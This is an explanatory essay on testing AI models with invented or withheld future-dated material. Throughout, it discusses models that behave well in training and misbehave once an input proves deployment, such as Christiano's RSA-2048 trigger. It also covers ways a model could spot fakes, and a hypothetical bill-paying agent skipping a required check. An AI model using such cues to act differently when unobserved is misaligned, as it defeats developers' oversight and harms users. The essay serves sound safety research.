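A model's ability to recognize forged documents is useful, but it makes the model harder to train on invented ones. If a developer writes fake news from 2030 to see how a model would act in that year, the model may behave well only because something in the text shows that the news is fake. A developer can easily forge some signs of a later date but cannot forge others in advance.

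### The factors of RSA-2048

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst inputs it could receive. A second model, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the first one behave badly, and training penalizes the first model for that behavior. If the adversary found every such input, the finished model would behave well on every input.

A deceptive model would defeat this method if it waited for proof that training was over. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post, illustrates this with an example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The model in his example behaves well until the two prime factors of RSA-2048 appear in its input, and then it behaves badly. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public contest, the RSA Factoring Challenge, and nobody has published its factors.

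Even if the adversary knew this rule exactly, it couldn't trigger it without first factoring RSA-2048. The model only has to multiply two numbers from its input and check whether the product equals RSA-2048. The multiplication would take about 95,000 single-digit multiplications by hand, but a computer does it almost instantly.

Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports using Claude to factor a smaller, 270-digit number from the same contest on 19 September 2026, and prints both factors. If a user pastes Weis's page into Claude Fable 5.1, which came out earlier that month, the model can multiply the factors to check them and infer that the page is very probably newer than its training.

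The inference isn't certain, because a developer with enough computing power might have found the factors earlier. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on the RSA encryption system, RSA-896 was factored with a faster implementation of a known method. The site estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor by that method, so an hour of computing for RSA-896 would become about four million years for RSA-2048.

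A better method could change that estimate. In early November, Kovacs (2026) still described 2048-bit keys as secure in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. At the end of that month, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini (2026) found no public evidence for it in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't say which systems are affected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem covers RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

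Even if somebody factors RSA-2048 soon, Christiano's argument will work with another puzzle. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

### Checking a date and checking a multiplication

The post generalizes the example to any property of an input that is easier to check than to produce, and suggests the date as one. A model can check proposed prime factors of RSA-2048 by multiplying them, and only one pair is correct, but it can't check the date of a news report this way. A model trained in 2026 doesn't know who won the 2028 US presidential election, so a report that names any plausible winner could be true as far as it can tell. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict the real winner to invent a 2030 that the model can't rule out.

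Faking most ordinary text from the future is far easier than factoring RSA-2048. But the real 2030 will also contain some records that are as hard to fake as the factors, and a model could wait for one of those.

### What a convincing 2030 would need

| Evidence | Can a developer invent it in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Dates, headlines, new people and companies | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Election results, prices and sports scores | Yes, because the model doesn't know the real ones |
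| Many sources that agree with one another | Partly, with effort that grows with the number of sources |
| New software that runs | Partly, by writing it or altering existing programs |
| A solution to an open mathematical problem | Only if somebody can solve it now |
| A signature from an existing bank or newspaper | Only with the help of whoever holds the key |
| A signed record that includes a public random number from 2030 | No |

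Invented documents are harder to keep consistent once a model can search. One email about an invented company is easy to write, but a model can then look for the company's website, its accounts, its customers' complaints and the careers of its staff. A hundred documents form 4,950 pairs, so if one pair in a thousand contains a contradiction, the collection has about five. Real documents also contradict one another, because people make mistakes and newspapers print corrections, so a collection with no contradictions could look suspicious too.

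New products are a problem mainly with agents, which run software as well as read about it. A developer can easily write release notes for a 2030 version of Python, but an agent that installs this version will expect the new features to work, and every package that supposedly depends on those features will need them to work too.

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a document, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. A developer can invent a company, give it a key and sign any number of documents in its name. To sign as an existing bank, the developer needs the bank's cooperation or a way to break the signature scheme. The recently discovered weaknesses might make some older signatures easier to forge. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, and if other organizations follow, most genuine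 signatures in 2030 will use those standards.

A signed time stamp proves only that a document existed by a certain day, and the document could be much older. To prove that a text was written after a certain day, its author has to include something that nobody could have known before then. Some organizations publish signed random numbers at regular intervals for purposes like this. A developer could make up a random number for a day in 2030, but not the publisher's signature on it.

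A model without tools would have difficulty checking signatures, but an agent that can run code could easily do so if it had the public key. The developer could rig the agent's tools during training so that forged signatures appeared valid. This might work, but the agent could find evidence of tampering if the same tools gave wrong answers to calculations it could do itself.

### A future date as a claim made today

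A model might assign a low probability to a future-dated document being real without detecting any flaw in it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would record. The camera is the whole procedure that collects the training data, from the events in the world to the software that copies web pages. Everything this camera recorded in training came from before the cutoff.

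If a language model receives an article dated 2050, it could predict the rest by working out how the world might have changed. It could also conclude that its training data contains nothing from 2050, so someone must have written the article before the cutoff and given it a false date. The second explanation requires only that a novelist or forecaster chose the date, or that someone mistyped it. If the model reaches that conclusion, a developer who wanted to see how it acts in 2050 would instead learn how it acts when someone pretends it is 2050.

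Hubinger and colleagues do not think a model must reason this way. Training texts have many different dates, and a model can't determine exactly when the collection stopped. Developers also fine-tune models on data newer than the original collection, so a model might predict that data collection will continue. They suggest that training on text in chronological order could help a model predict later text.

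Their best guess in 2023 was that the models of the time mostly imagined an altered present. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present, even when asked for an authentic text from a later date. They also asked text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing obvious in the text tied the excerpt to a particular year.

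The model's judgments were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting a report of Democratic midterm success in years without midterms and a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers called this evidence preliminary and indirect, and concluded only "weakly" that GPT-3.5 took text about the future for fiction. They removed an earlier example, in which adding a future date seemed to improve the model's answer, after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

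That model seems to have reacted to the date without checking whether the article fitted it. An invented future would probably have worked about as well as a real one. A newer model that has learned when midterms take place and can look up the weather would be harder to fool.

Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments on date disbelief used newer models but didn't test how often they would catch a false date. Every document was dated 2026, the actual year, so the results only show how often Gemini doubts a true date.

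### How many forgeries get through

Suppose a model finds a flaw in 90% of fake inputs from 2030 and mistakenly flags 5% of real ones. If it misbehaves only when it finds no flaw, it would misbehave on 95% of real inputs and 10% of fakes. Training on 10,000 fakes would then penalize the misbehaviour about 1,000 times, which would probably eliminate it. Fakes can therefore be worth using even if the model detects most of them.

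This test separates real inputs from fakes by 95 − 10 = 85 percentage points. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest separation that any test could achieve, so here it must be at least 0.85. It also limits how often a model can guess correctly. If half of the inputs are real and half are fake, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + total variation distance)/2,

which is 92.5% for a distance of 0.85. A model may fall short of this limit, but as models improve, they can run better tests on the same fakes.

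For example, suppose a model checks each input for several unrelated kinds of flaw and misbehaves only if it finds none. Each check catches 20% of fakes and wrongly flags 0.5% of real inputs, independently of the other checks.

| Number of checks | Fakes that pass | Real inputs that pass | Penalties from 10,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 95% | 1,074 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 90% | 115 |
| 40 | 0.013% | 82% | about 1 |

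With ten checks, the rates are close to those in the first example. With forty, training almost never penalizes the rule, which would still cause harm on 82% of real inputs. An agent working through a folder of forty files could easily have that many chances to notice something.

The table is probably too pessimistic about the developer's chances, because flaws tend to occur together in careless fakes, and a careful fake may have none that the model can detect. If 5% of fakes are that good, training on 10,000 fakes produces at least 500 penalties, however many checks the model runs. The developer may therefore do better to spend money on a few hundred excellent fakes than on slightly improving a million mediocre ones.

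It is less clear whether each penalty teaches the model to drop the harmful rule or to keep it and get better at spotting fakes. Dropping the rule seems more likely when the fakes are good and the model would need a lot of new knowledge to catch them. If the fakes share an obvious pattern, such as surnames that a text generator overuses, learning to recognize the pattern could be easier than giving up the rule.

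A small total variation distance can also be misleading. Suppose 1% of real inputs in 2030 contain a signed random number from that year, no fake contains one, and the two kinds of input are otherwise identical. The distance is then 0.01. A rule that triggers only on a valid number would never be penalized in training, but it would trigger 10,000 times a day on a service that handles a million requests a day.

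Even perfect fakes would leave some risk. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that misbehaves at random, with the same fixed probability on every input in training and in use. If every value of that probability is equally likely at first, and the model then behaves well on *n* training inputs, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in *m* later uses is

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

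After 10,000 clean training inputs, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 100 uses and 50% over the next 10,000. These estimates hold only if the model can't distinguish training from use.

### Leaving out what nobody can fake

Signed records are hard to forge, but a developer could leave them out. Many real emails and files are unsigned, so an invented 2030 without signatures might still look ordinary. Leaving them out would make no difference to a model that cannot check them.

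The objection to leaving signatures out of fake inputs is that their absence is itself a clue. Suppose 30% of real inputs in 2030 carry a signature that an agent can check, and no fake does. Training would quickly remove the rule "misbehave when there is no signature", because it would be penalized on every fake. But training would never penalize "misbehave when there is a valid signature", since no fake would trigger that rule, and 30% of real inputs would then trigger it.

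The developer can avoid this by removing signatures from real inputs too, both in training and after release. Applying the same filter to real and fake inputs never increases the total variation distance between them and often reduces it. The model could still detect the filter, but it could not use that to determine whether it was in training.

Such a filter would keep an agent from seeing signatures, so the agent couldn't use them to detect a fraudulent invoice or a tampered program. The filter would also have to recognize every kind of hard-to-fake evidence that appears by 2030, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet. For example, it would have to remove a proof of a famous theorem, even though the proof contains no signature.

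Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related proposal for pre-training, in which a developer could remove the information that makes an imagined situation seem implausible. They warn that this fails if the model starts predicting the filter. For example, a model whose training data never mentions a major country might infer that somebody had removed the references to it.

They also recommend labelling training documents with their dates and web addresses, and making those labels as genuine as possible. Training would then give the model good evidence that a label with a later date is reliable. They think a developer could safely use false labels in testing, as long as none ever appears in training. Training on invented documents dated 2030 would break that rule. A developer might therefore have to choose between penalizing bad behaviour in fake futures and keeping date labels credible for later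 tests.

### Describing an input instead of writing it

Christiano's own proposal for the RSA-2048 problem doesn't require anyone to write the trigger. The adversary produces a pseudo-input, a description such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and training penalizes the model if it would behave unacceptably on an input that fits. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* modifies this proposal to give more weight to situations that are likely to arise in use. An overseer, which could be a stronger AI system working with people, estimates two probabilities:

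- the chance that an input in real use fits the description
- the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if one does

The product of the two probabilities estimates how much that kind of input contributes to the risk, and training penalizes the model accordingly. For "an input that proves the date is after release", the first probability is high, since ordinary news is enough to prove it. The second is harder to estimate because the overseer can't run the model on real examples, so it has to examine the model's internal workings.

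The post also sees some reason for optimism, because the overseer can ignore any property that the model can't test. Such a property can't affect the model's behaviour. But the method needs a way to inspect the model's internals that the model can't fool, and a network might implement its trigger in a form that nobody recognizes.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a current plan with the same aim. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the network acquires it, and use what they find to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They would then train the model to lower that estimate. The method would need no examples of inputs that cause the failure, but it would need a description of the inputs the model will receive. A developer would still have to guess what those inputs will be like in 2030,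 though the description could be much less detailed than a fake newspaper.

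## What changing the dates in training text achieves

A developer who wants text from a later year can change one date in a prompt, change every date in a training collection, invent reports of later events, or invent a complete record of the year. Each method after the first changes evidence that the previous one doesn't, so training can penalize a date-dependent rule that it would otherwise miss.

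| Method | A rule that training could penalize | A rule that it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New date in the prompt | Misbehave when the date line says 2031 | Misbehave when the date line and the files both say 2031 |
| Every year shifted by a constant | Misbehave when the date line and the files both say 2031 | Misbehave on news of an event from after release |
| Invented documents about later events | Misbehave on news of an unfamiliar event from 2031 | Misbehave once many separate sources confirm the event |
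| Whole invented archive | Misbehave once many separate sources confirm the event | Misbehave on a signed random number from 2031 |

A developer can put the altered text in a model's input, let the model act and penalize what it does wrong. Alternatively, the developer can train the model to predict the altered text, so that its weights reflect a later year, and then test its behavior. Most published experiments measured only whether the model adopted the new year or fact. They show how deeply each kind of alteration affects a model, but provide little evidence about whether it would remove a harmful rule.

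### One line of the prompt

Putting a target year in the system prompt worked best with a version of OLMo 2 1B that van Adrichem and colleagues had fine-tuned with such prompts. Its stated year was right for 94.6% of 351 targets and off by less than half a year on average. A version without this fine-tuning was right for 50.7% and off by nearly seven years on average.

The prepared model's 1.7% success rate for verb tense amounts to six of those targets. A model unaffected by the prompt would still get one right, the year at which its verbs always switch tense. With either version, the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030, even when the prompt gave the year as 1900 or 2250.

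Larger models did better, but not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year for every target, and its tense-based year was right for 53.3% of them. Qwen3.5-9B also stated every year correctly, but its tense-based year was right for only 1.1%. Gemma 3 4B did better on tense (39.9%) than on the stated year (23.1%). These scores count only exact matches, so a model whose tense-based year was one year off for every target would score zero. The 53.3% may therefore understate how far the prompt moved the largest model's tense-based year.

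Drawing random years for the date line can still remove rules that depend on that line, provided the range includes the year that triggers them. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes a model that researchers trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first. The model generalized to this behaviour from its existing knowledge, without any training examples of it. A developer who drew stated years from 2020 to 2045 would not have found it.

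### Adding a constant to every year

To alter the training text itself, van Adrichem and colleagues took the fine-tuning examples for OLMo 2 1B and added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999. They trained eight models in this way, with constants from −35 to +200, and tested them without giving a date. The table shows six of them. The last column is the average, over the years 1900 to 2250, of

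−log(probability of the correct tense),

where the correct tense is past before the target year and present or future from then on. This loss is 0 for a model that is always right and 0.69 for one that gives both tenses equal probability.

| Constant | Target year | Stated year | Tense-based year | Tense loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 0.72 |
| −6 | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 0.47 |
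| +6 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 0.81 |
| +18 | 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 1.24 |
| +35 | 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 1.52 |
| +200 | 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 0.31 |

The stated year is within a year of the target for every shift. The tense-based year reaches 2029 and nearly reaches 2041, but it is eight years short of 2058 and is only 2022 when the target is 2223. It stays at 2020 for all four past targets, including the two not shown, so coming within three years of 2017 doesn't show that the shift worked.

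The losses suggest that the model usually prefers the past tense even for years after 2041, so the result for 2041 does not mean that fine-tuning simply moved the boundary between past and future by 18 years. For every year before 2040, the model correctly leans towards the past tense, so its loss there is at most 0.69. The average over all 351 years is 1.24, so the loss for the years from 2040 onward must average at least 1.6. That corresponds to a typical probability of 20% or less for the present or future tense.

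The low loss for 2223 has a similar explanation. If the model had switched tense cleanly at 2022, it would have used the wrong tense for the next two centuries and had a much higher loss, so it must favour the past tense for a typical year in that period. The unshifted model did about as well, with a loss of 0.30, when the prompt gave the year as 2223. Chat models may treat "In 2150 there" as the opening of a science-fiction story, and most stories are in the past tense.

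Direct edits to the weights were more precise, but each moved only one of the two years. One method finds where a network stores a single fact and overwrites it. When applied to sentences like "The current year is", it moved the stated year to all eight targets but left the tense-based year between 2020 and 2023. Another method changed the links between individual years and verb tenses. It moved the tense-based year to within six years of every target, with losses of 0.10 or less, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. This edit used 80% of the years between the old present and the target, so it may have rewritten the tense for each year separately without changing a general sense of the present.

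A developer who checked only the stated year would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning on shifted dates had moved the model's whole sense of time. Nobody has shown that harmful behaviour would depend on either the stated year or the year implied by the model's choice of tense, so how much this matters for safety is unclear. But harmful behaviour could depend on whatever produces the tense, in which case training that changes only the stated year might never trigger it.

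These experiments shifted only the fine-tuning data. Pre-training determines the tense-based year, so shifting all the years in the pre-training data should move it by the same amount, but no one appears to have trained such a model. The model would also learn false dates for everything, so a developer could test it but probably wouldn't want to release it. If 18 were added to every year, for example, the model would learn that the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2037 and the Second World War ended in 1963.

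Adding a constant to every four-digit number also damages text that has nothing to do with dates. With a constant of 18, the sum 1200 + 1300 = 2500 becomes 1218 + 1318 = 2518, which is wrong. Software that recognizes dates could avoid this, but it would leave the events unchanged. A report of a pandemic in 2037 describes an event already covered in the model's training data, so it would not trigger a rule that depends on unfamiliar news.

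### The same economy in 2008 and 2030

Economists have changed the dates in forecasting prompts for a different reason. They want to measure how well language models forecast, but the models' training data often includes the outcome. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether the date itself affects the forecasts. They gave a model the current US interest rate, growth and inflation and asked it to forecast one of the three a year ahead. They then changed the date to 15 February 2030 and gave it the same figures, relabelled as coming from late 2029 and January 2030.

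Both prompts told the model not to use any knowledge from the last three years before the real date, apart from the figures supplied. If a model followed this instruction and the date did not affect its forecasts in any other way, it would make the same forecasts from both prompts. The researchers tested this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. Every model failed the test, making different forecasts from the two prompts for all three quantities. After a correction for testing many dates, the probability of differences this large arising by chance was below 0.0001 in each case. The models also failed a second version of the test that let them use knowledge up to the real date.

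The largest differences came around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, the figures were 0.8% growth, 3.7% inflation and a 1% interest rate. With the real date in the prompt, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession, and they forecast lower values for all three than with the 2030 date. With the 2030 date, they treated rising inflation as the bigger danger. For May 2021, all three models forecast higher growth with the real date because they identified a recovery from Covid-19.

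The real date seems to act as a cue for what a model learned about that period. The model has no such information about 2030, so it must rely on the figures and on general economics. This also explains why the date has a systematic effect on forecasts, which depend on what was happening at the time, but mostly produced noise in exam questions such as finding the zeros of a polynomial.

Eliseev and Seleznev also tested whether the models distinguish one future date from another, allowing knowledge up to August 2025 and varying the date as far as 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between the real date and 2030. Qwen3 was a partial exception. Its growth forecasts depended on the month, and with the figures for February 2025, its forecasts varied about as much among future dates as between the real date and 2030. For the other two models, 2031 and 2034 are probably almost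 interchangeable, at least in this task. Randomizing the stated year over many future years may therefore add less variety than one would expect from the number of years.

Eliseev and Seleznev caution that a failed test does not prove that a model used forbidden knowledge. The model might have misunderstood which date was the limit, or it might treat certain years differently for an unrelated reason, such as how often they appear in science fiction. A developer who puts 2030 in a prompt can lose what the model knows about the original period without gaining any information about 2030.

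### Training a model on events that never happened

To change the events as well as the dates, a developer needs facts about the later year. Zhao and colleagues could move Llama 2's answers towards 2022 because its training data already included some facts about that year. No training data yet records the events of 2031, so a developer would have to invent them.

Synthetic document fine-tuning is the main method for teaching a model invented facts. It begins with a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world in which some claim is true. A language model lists the kinds of documents that would exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes thousands of them and revises each one. The developer trains the target model to predict these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages so that the model doesn't keep bringing up the claim. Anthropic already trains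 Claude on generated documents that reflect its constitution, so adding documents about later years would not require a new kind of training.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply models believe claims they have learned this way. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They looked for three signs of belief:

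- The model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.
- It keeps to the claim when told that it was just fine-tuned on something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- Its internal activations for the claim resemble those for statements it knows to be true.

Models fine-tuned on documents usually passed these tests, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge, as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law does. A persuasive system prompt also made the model use the claim in its work, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Directly editing the weights worked worst. Long reasoning made no consistent difference to the beliefs instilled by documents, and these beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

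Some of the implanted false claims concerned events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. In their hardest test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the other false claims but none of those about events after the cutoff. This result seems encouraging for teaching a model about 2031, though two details make it less so.

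For these claims, the researchers picked real events that had surprised people, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and used false versions in which the events had not happened. If a model's training data contains nothing about Assad's fall, it takes little further training to make the model say he is still in power. When asked directly, the fine-tuned model also declined to answer about 20% of the time because the event was after its cutoff, and the scores exclude those refusals. The experiment was therefore closer to testing whether a model will retain outdated information than to testing whether it will accept new information.

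The appendices suggest how to write better documents. Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones, some with unfilled placeholders for names, and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents state the claim clearly and agree with the universe context strengthened the model's belief much more than making them realistic. Varying the documents also helped the model apply the claim to new problems. Naming famous people and institutions made hardly any difference.

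However, an implanted belief can leave traces. The generated documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim. Realism may therefore matter more for a safety test than for implanting the belief, since a model that can identify an implanted belief may also infer why its developer implanted it.

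Convincing a model of something also doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will change. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports using this method to convince a model that AIs are moral persons. The model readily accepted the claim, and its answers to questions about the moral importance of AIs changed considerably in some contexts but very little in others. A model could believe that the year is 2031 but act on that belief in only some of its work.

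### From single facts to a whole year

The closest published experiment to implanting beliefs about the future in a model is from November 2026. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, so that each new fact wouldn't need its own training run. They had a language model write 10,280 false facts, about a quarter of them events after the model's cutoff, and then generate documents about them. One false fact was that a space probe discovered in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished. A training document about it mentions observations from 11 December 2026, which was still in the future when the paper came out.

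The researchers counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B did so 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Harder tests required the model to apply the fact, for example in debugging code or estimating a quantity. On every one of those tests, this training worked less well for events after the cutoff than a separate training run for each fact did. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no knowledge of such events, so it attributes them to the prompt. Attributing news to the prompt is sensible, but it is a problem for a developer who wants the model to treat invented news as its own knowledge.

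Penalizing the model for mentioning the tag helped, although the model may only have learned not to mention it. In a few tests of harmful behaviour, the tag did not clearly work better than the same text in an ordinary system prompt. The experiments were early and used small models.

The facts in this study are unrelated. In one document the Great Red Spot has vanished, and in another physicists have discovered a new force in March 2026, but no document describes a world where both are true. No published experiment appears to have implanted a consistent later present in a model, with its own leaders, prices, companies and news, and then tested how the model behaved. It is therefore unknown whether such training would teach a model to doubt real news.

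Some methods exist for generating text set in the future. *Time-R1* (2025) includes a prompt for projecting trends to a future date and writing three plausible news headlines with short abstracts. Separate runs could easily contradict each other, for example by naming different winners of the same election. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024) defines a task closer to writing an archive. The model must generate all the documents from one year using the documents from all earlier years, so each new word depends on those years as well as on the words before it.

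The documents in that paper's experiments are abstracts. To get from 2026 to 2031, a developer would have to repeat the step five times, feeding each invented year into the next. This would keep later years consistent with earlier ones, but any early mistake would carry into every later year.

Contradictions between invented events are probably a bigger obstacle than money. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents for one claim, and found that 10,000 or fewer were usually enough to implant a plausible claim. At that price, 10,000 documents on each of 500 invented events would cost about $10,000. But the 500 universe contexts would form 124,750 pairs, and any pair might contain a contradiction. Since agreement between documents mattered so much for a single claim, a developer should probably spend more effort on checking the contexts than on improving the prose.

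A model that absorbed all this might also become worse at telling what is real from what is fictional. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, and found that a separate training run on documents about one false fact made a model worse at this. Their own method preserved most of the ability. Training on a whole invented year could plausibly do more damage, so a developer should check afterwards that the model can still recognize fiction.

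### Five documents for January 2031

Suppose a developer in December 2026 has an agent that pays a company's bills. The agent must phone a supplier before it sends money to a new account number. The developer wants to know whether the agent will still make that call in 2031.

Changing the date line takes seconds, but the files will still be from 2026. If the developer adds five to every year in them, "Thursday, 12 March 2026" becomes "Thursday, 12 March 2031", but that date will be a Wednesday. Files from 2025 work better because 2025 and 2031 both begin on a Wednesday and neither is a leap year, so adding six keeps every weekday right. However, adding six also moves the 2024 US presidential election to 2030, when no presidential election is due. None of these files contains any news from after the agent's release.

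The developer therefore invents five documents:

1. a news report from Tuesday, 14 January 2031, saying that Calder Bank failed the day before
2. an email from a supplier on 20 January, saying that its Calder account is frozen and giving a new account number
3. the supplier's invoice from 6 January, with the old number
4. the company's payment rules, last revised in 2029, which require the phone call
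5. a log from the payment software

Five documents form only ten pairs, so the developer can check every pair by hand. The log might show a transfer from Calder on 15 January, two days after the bank failed. That error is easy to correct, but other problems involve facts outside the five documents. If Calder is supposed to be a century old, the agent may notice that it doesn't recognize the bank. Giving the bank a founding date of 2028 solves this. If the news report quotes the US president, that president cannot be Donald Trump, whose second and last term ends in January 2029. The developer has to invent a winner of the 2028 election and use the same name in every later document.

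The software log is harder to get right. A log copied from a 2026 machine will list versions that would be several years old in 2031. Many companies run old software, so this alone isn't proof of a fake date, but an agent that finds no newer version anywhere on the machine has more reason to be suspicious. If the agent can search the web, it will find no trace of Calder Bank unless the developer also fakes the search results.

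Suppose the agent makes the phone call in all 300 runs. The developer can then be 95% confident that, with these five documents, the chance of the agent skipping the call is below about 1%. The result is also good evidence that neither a 2031 date nor an unfamiliar bank failure is enough on its own to trigger this misbehaviour. It is much weaker evidence about other situations, so 300 different sets of documents would be a better test than 300 runs on one set.

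The result does not rule out that the agent follows a rule of waiting for confirmation from several independent websites, because it never saw any. The agent may also have phoned because it thought the documents were a test. If it calls Calder Bank fictional in its reasoning, we can infer little from the run about how it will respond to a real bank failure in 2031. It is encouraging if the agent never questions whether the bank is real, but the model may have had doubts that it did not write down.

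Comparing versions of the test can help show why an agent failed it. Suppose the agent skips the call in 30 of the 300 runs with invented documents, but in only 3 of 300 with real files from 2026. The difference is nearly five standard errors, so something about the invented documents is affecting the agent. To check whether the year is responsible, the developer could write a third version with the same bank failure dated early 2026, before the agent's cutoff. If the agent skips the call about as often in that version, the cause is probably the invented story rather than the date. If it skips the call only in the 2031 version, the developer has found date-conditioned behaviour and can start training against it.

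## Testing with real events the model has not seen

The failure of Calder Bank never happened, so an agent could find something wrong with it. A real event can be just as unfamiliar to a model if its developer ends the training text early. Suppose a developer in December 2026 trains a model only on text from before December 2025. Everything that has happened since is then a withheld event, which is real but lies in the future from the model's standpoint. If *c* is the date of the last training text and *t* is the true date, the developer can test the model on any material whose latest real event *e* satisfies

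*c* < *e* ≤ *t*.

That year's record includes the things hardest to fake, such as new software that runs, thousands of websites that mostly agree and signed random numbers. The developer's main difficulty is keeping all of it out of training.

### Models with early cutoffs

Finance researchers have built several models of this kind to test how well a model would have forecast past markets. A model trained on text from 2021 can't be tested fairly on the markets of 2020, because its training data already includes the outcome. The idea goes back to at least 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a series from that year called TiMaGPT, twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

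In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016.

Example answers for post-training are harder to find, because the people or models that write them know what happened later. Yan and colleagues had a 2026 model turn documents from each year into questions and answers. A script then discarded any pair containing words not in the source document, apart from connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This rule blocks later facts, but the 2026 model still chose what to ask.

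Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, instead trained a model on web text in time order and saved a copy at the end of each year. They conclude that an early cutoff reduces performance "very little". This holds on some tests. On one of everyday physical reasoning, their largest 2024 model scored 78.9% and Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 4B scored 80.0%. On easy science questions, however, it scored 54.4% and Gemma scored 81.8%. The 2024 model is missing little history, so this gap probably comes from the amount and quality of its training text rather than its cutoff.

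The training data for other models ends much earlier. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents one whose pre-training and post-training data include nothing from after 1999. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM mostly on digitized library books. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931.

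| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Training text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | yearly, 2013–2024 | about 100 billion per model |
| Kelly and colleagues' largest | 4 billion | yearly, 2013–2024 | 1 trillion in total |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion |
| talkie | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 260 billion |

Yan and colleagues have used their models for a kind of withheld-event test, which measured forecasting rather than safety. Each year's model judged whether headlines from the following year were good or bad for a company's share price. A simulated portfolio based on these judgements had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, of 3.20. The ratio was 3.65 when the 2024 model judged the headlines from every year. The models' judgements were therefore useful for a year they had never seen, and hindsight made the results look better.

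None of these models could do the bill-paying job from the last section. Kelly and colleagues' fine-tuned model followed about 31% of the checkable instructions in IFEval, and talkie's correct programs were all single lines or small changes to examples it had been shown. These models show that a developer can enforce an early cutoff, but a useful safety test needs a far more capable model.

### Finding leaks of later knowledge

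One way to check a cutoff is to measure how badly the model predicts descriptions of later events. Levine and colleagues used

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text)/(length of the text in bytes),

which is higher for more surprising text. They applied it to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's average surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in historical models near their cutoffs, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which has read about the whole period. DatedGPT's 2020 model also predicts company headlines steadily worse after 2020.

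A few leaked documents would barely change such averages, so Luo and colleagues also tested recall. They asked about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025 and required both the right year and some correct detail. One version of TypewriterLM met both requirements for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and for one of the 1,168 after it (0.1%). But a model that recalls only one in sixteen of the events it should know will also miss most leaked ones. If it recalls both kinds equally often, that one success suggests that about sixteen later events had leaked.

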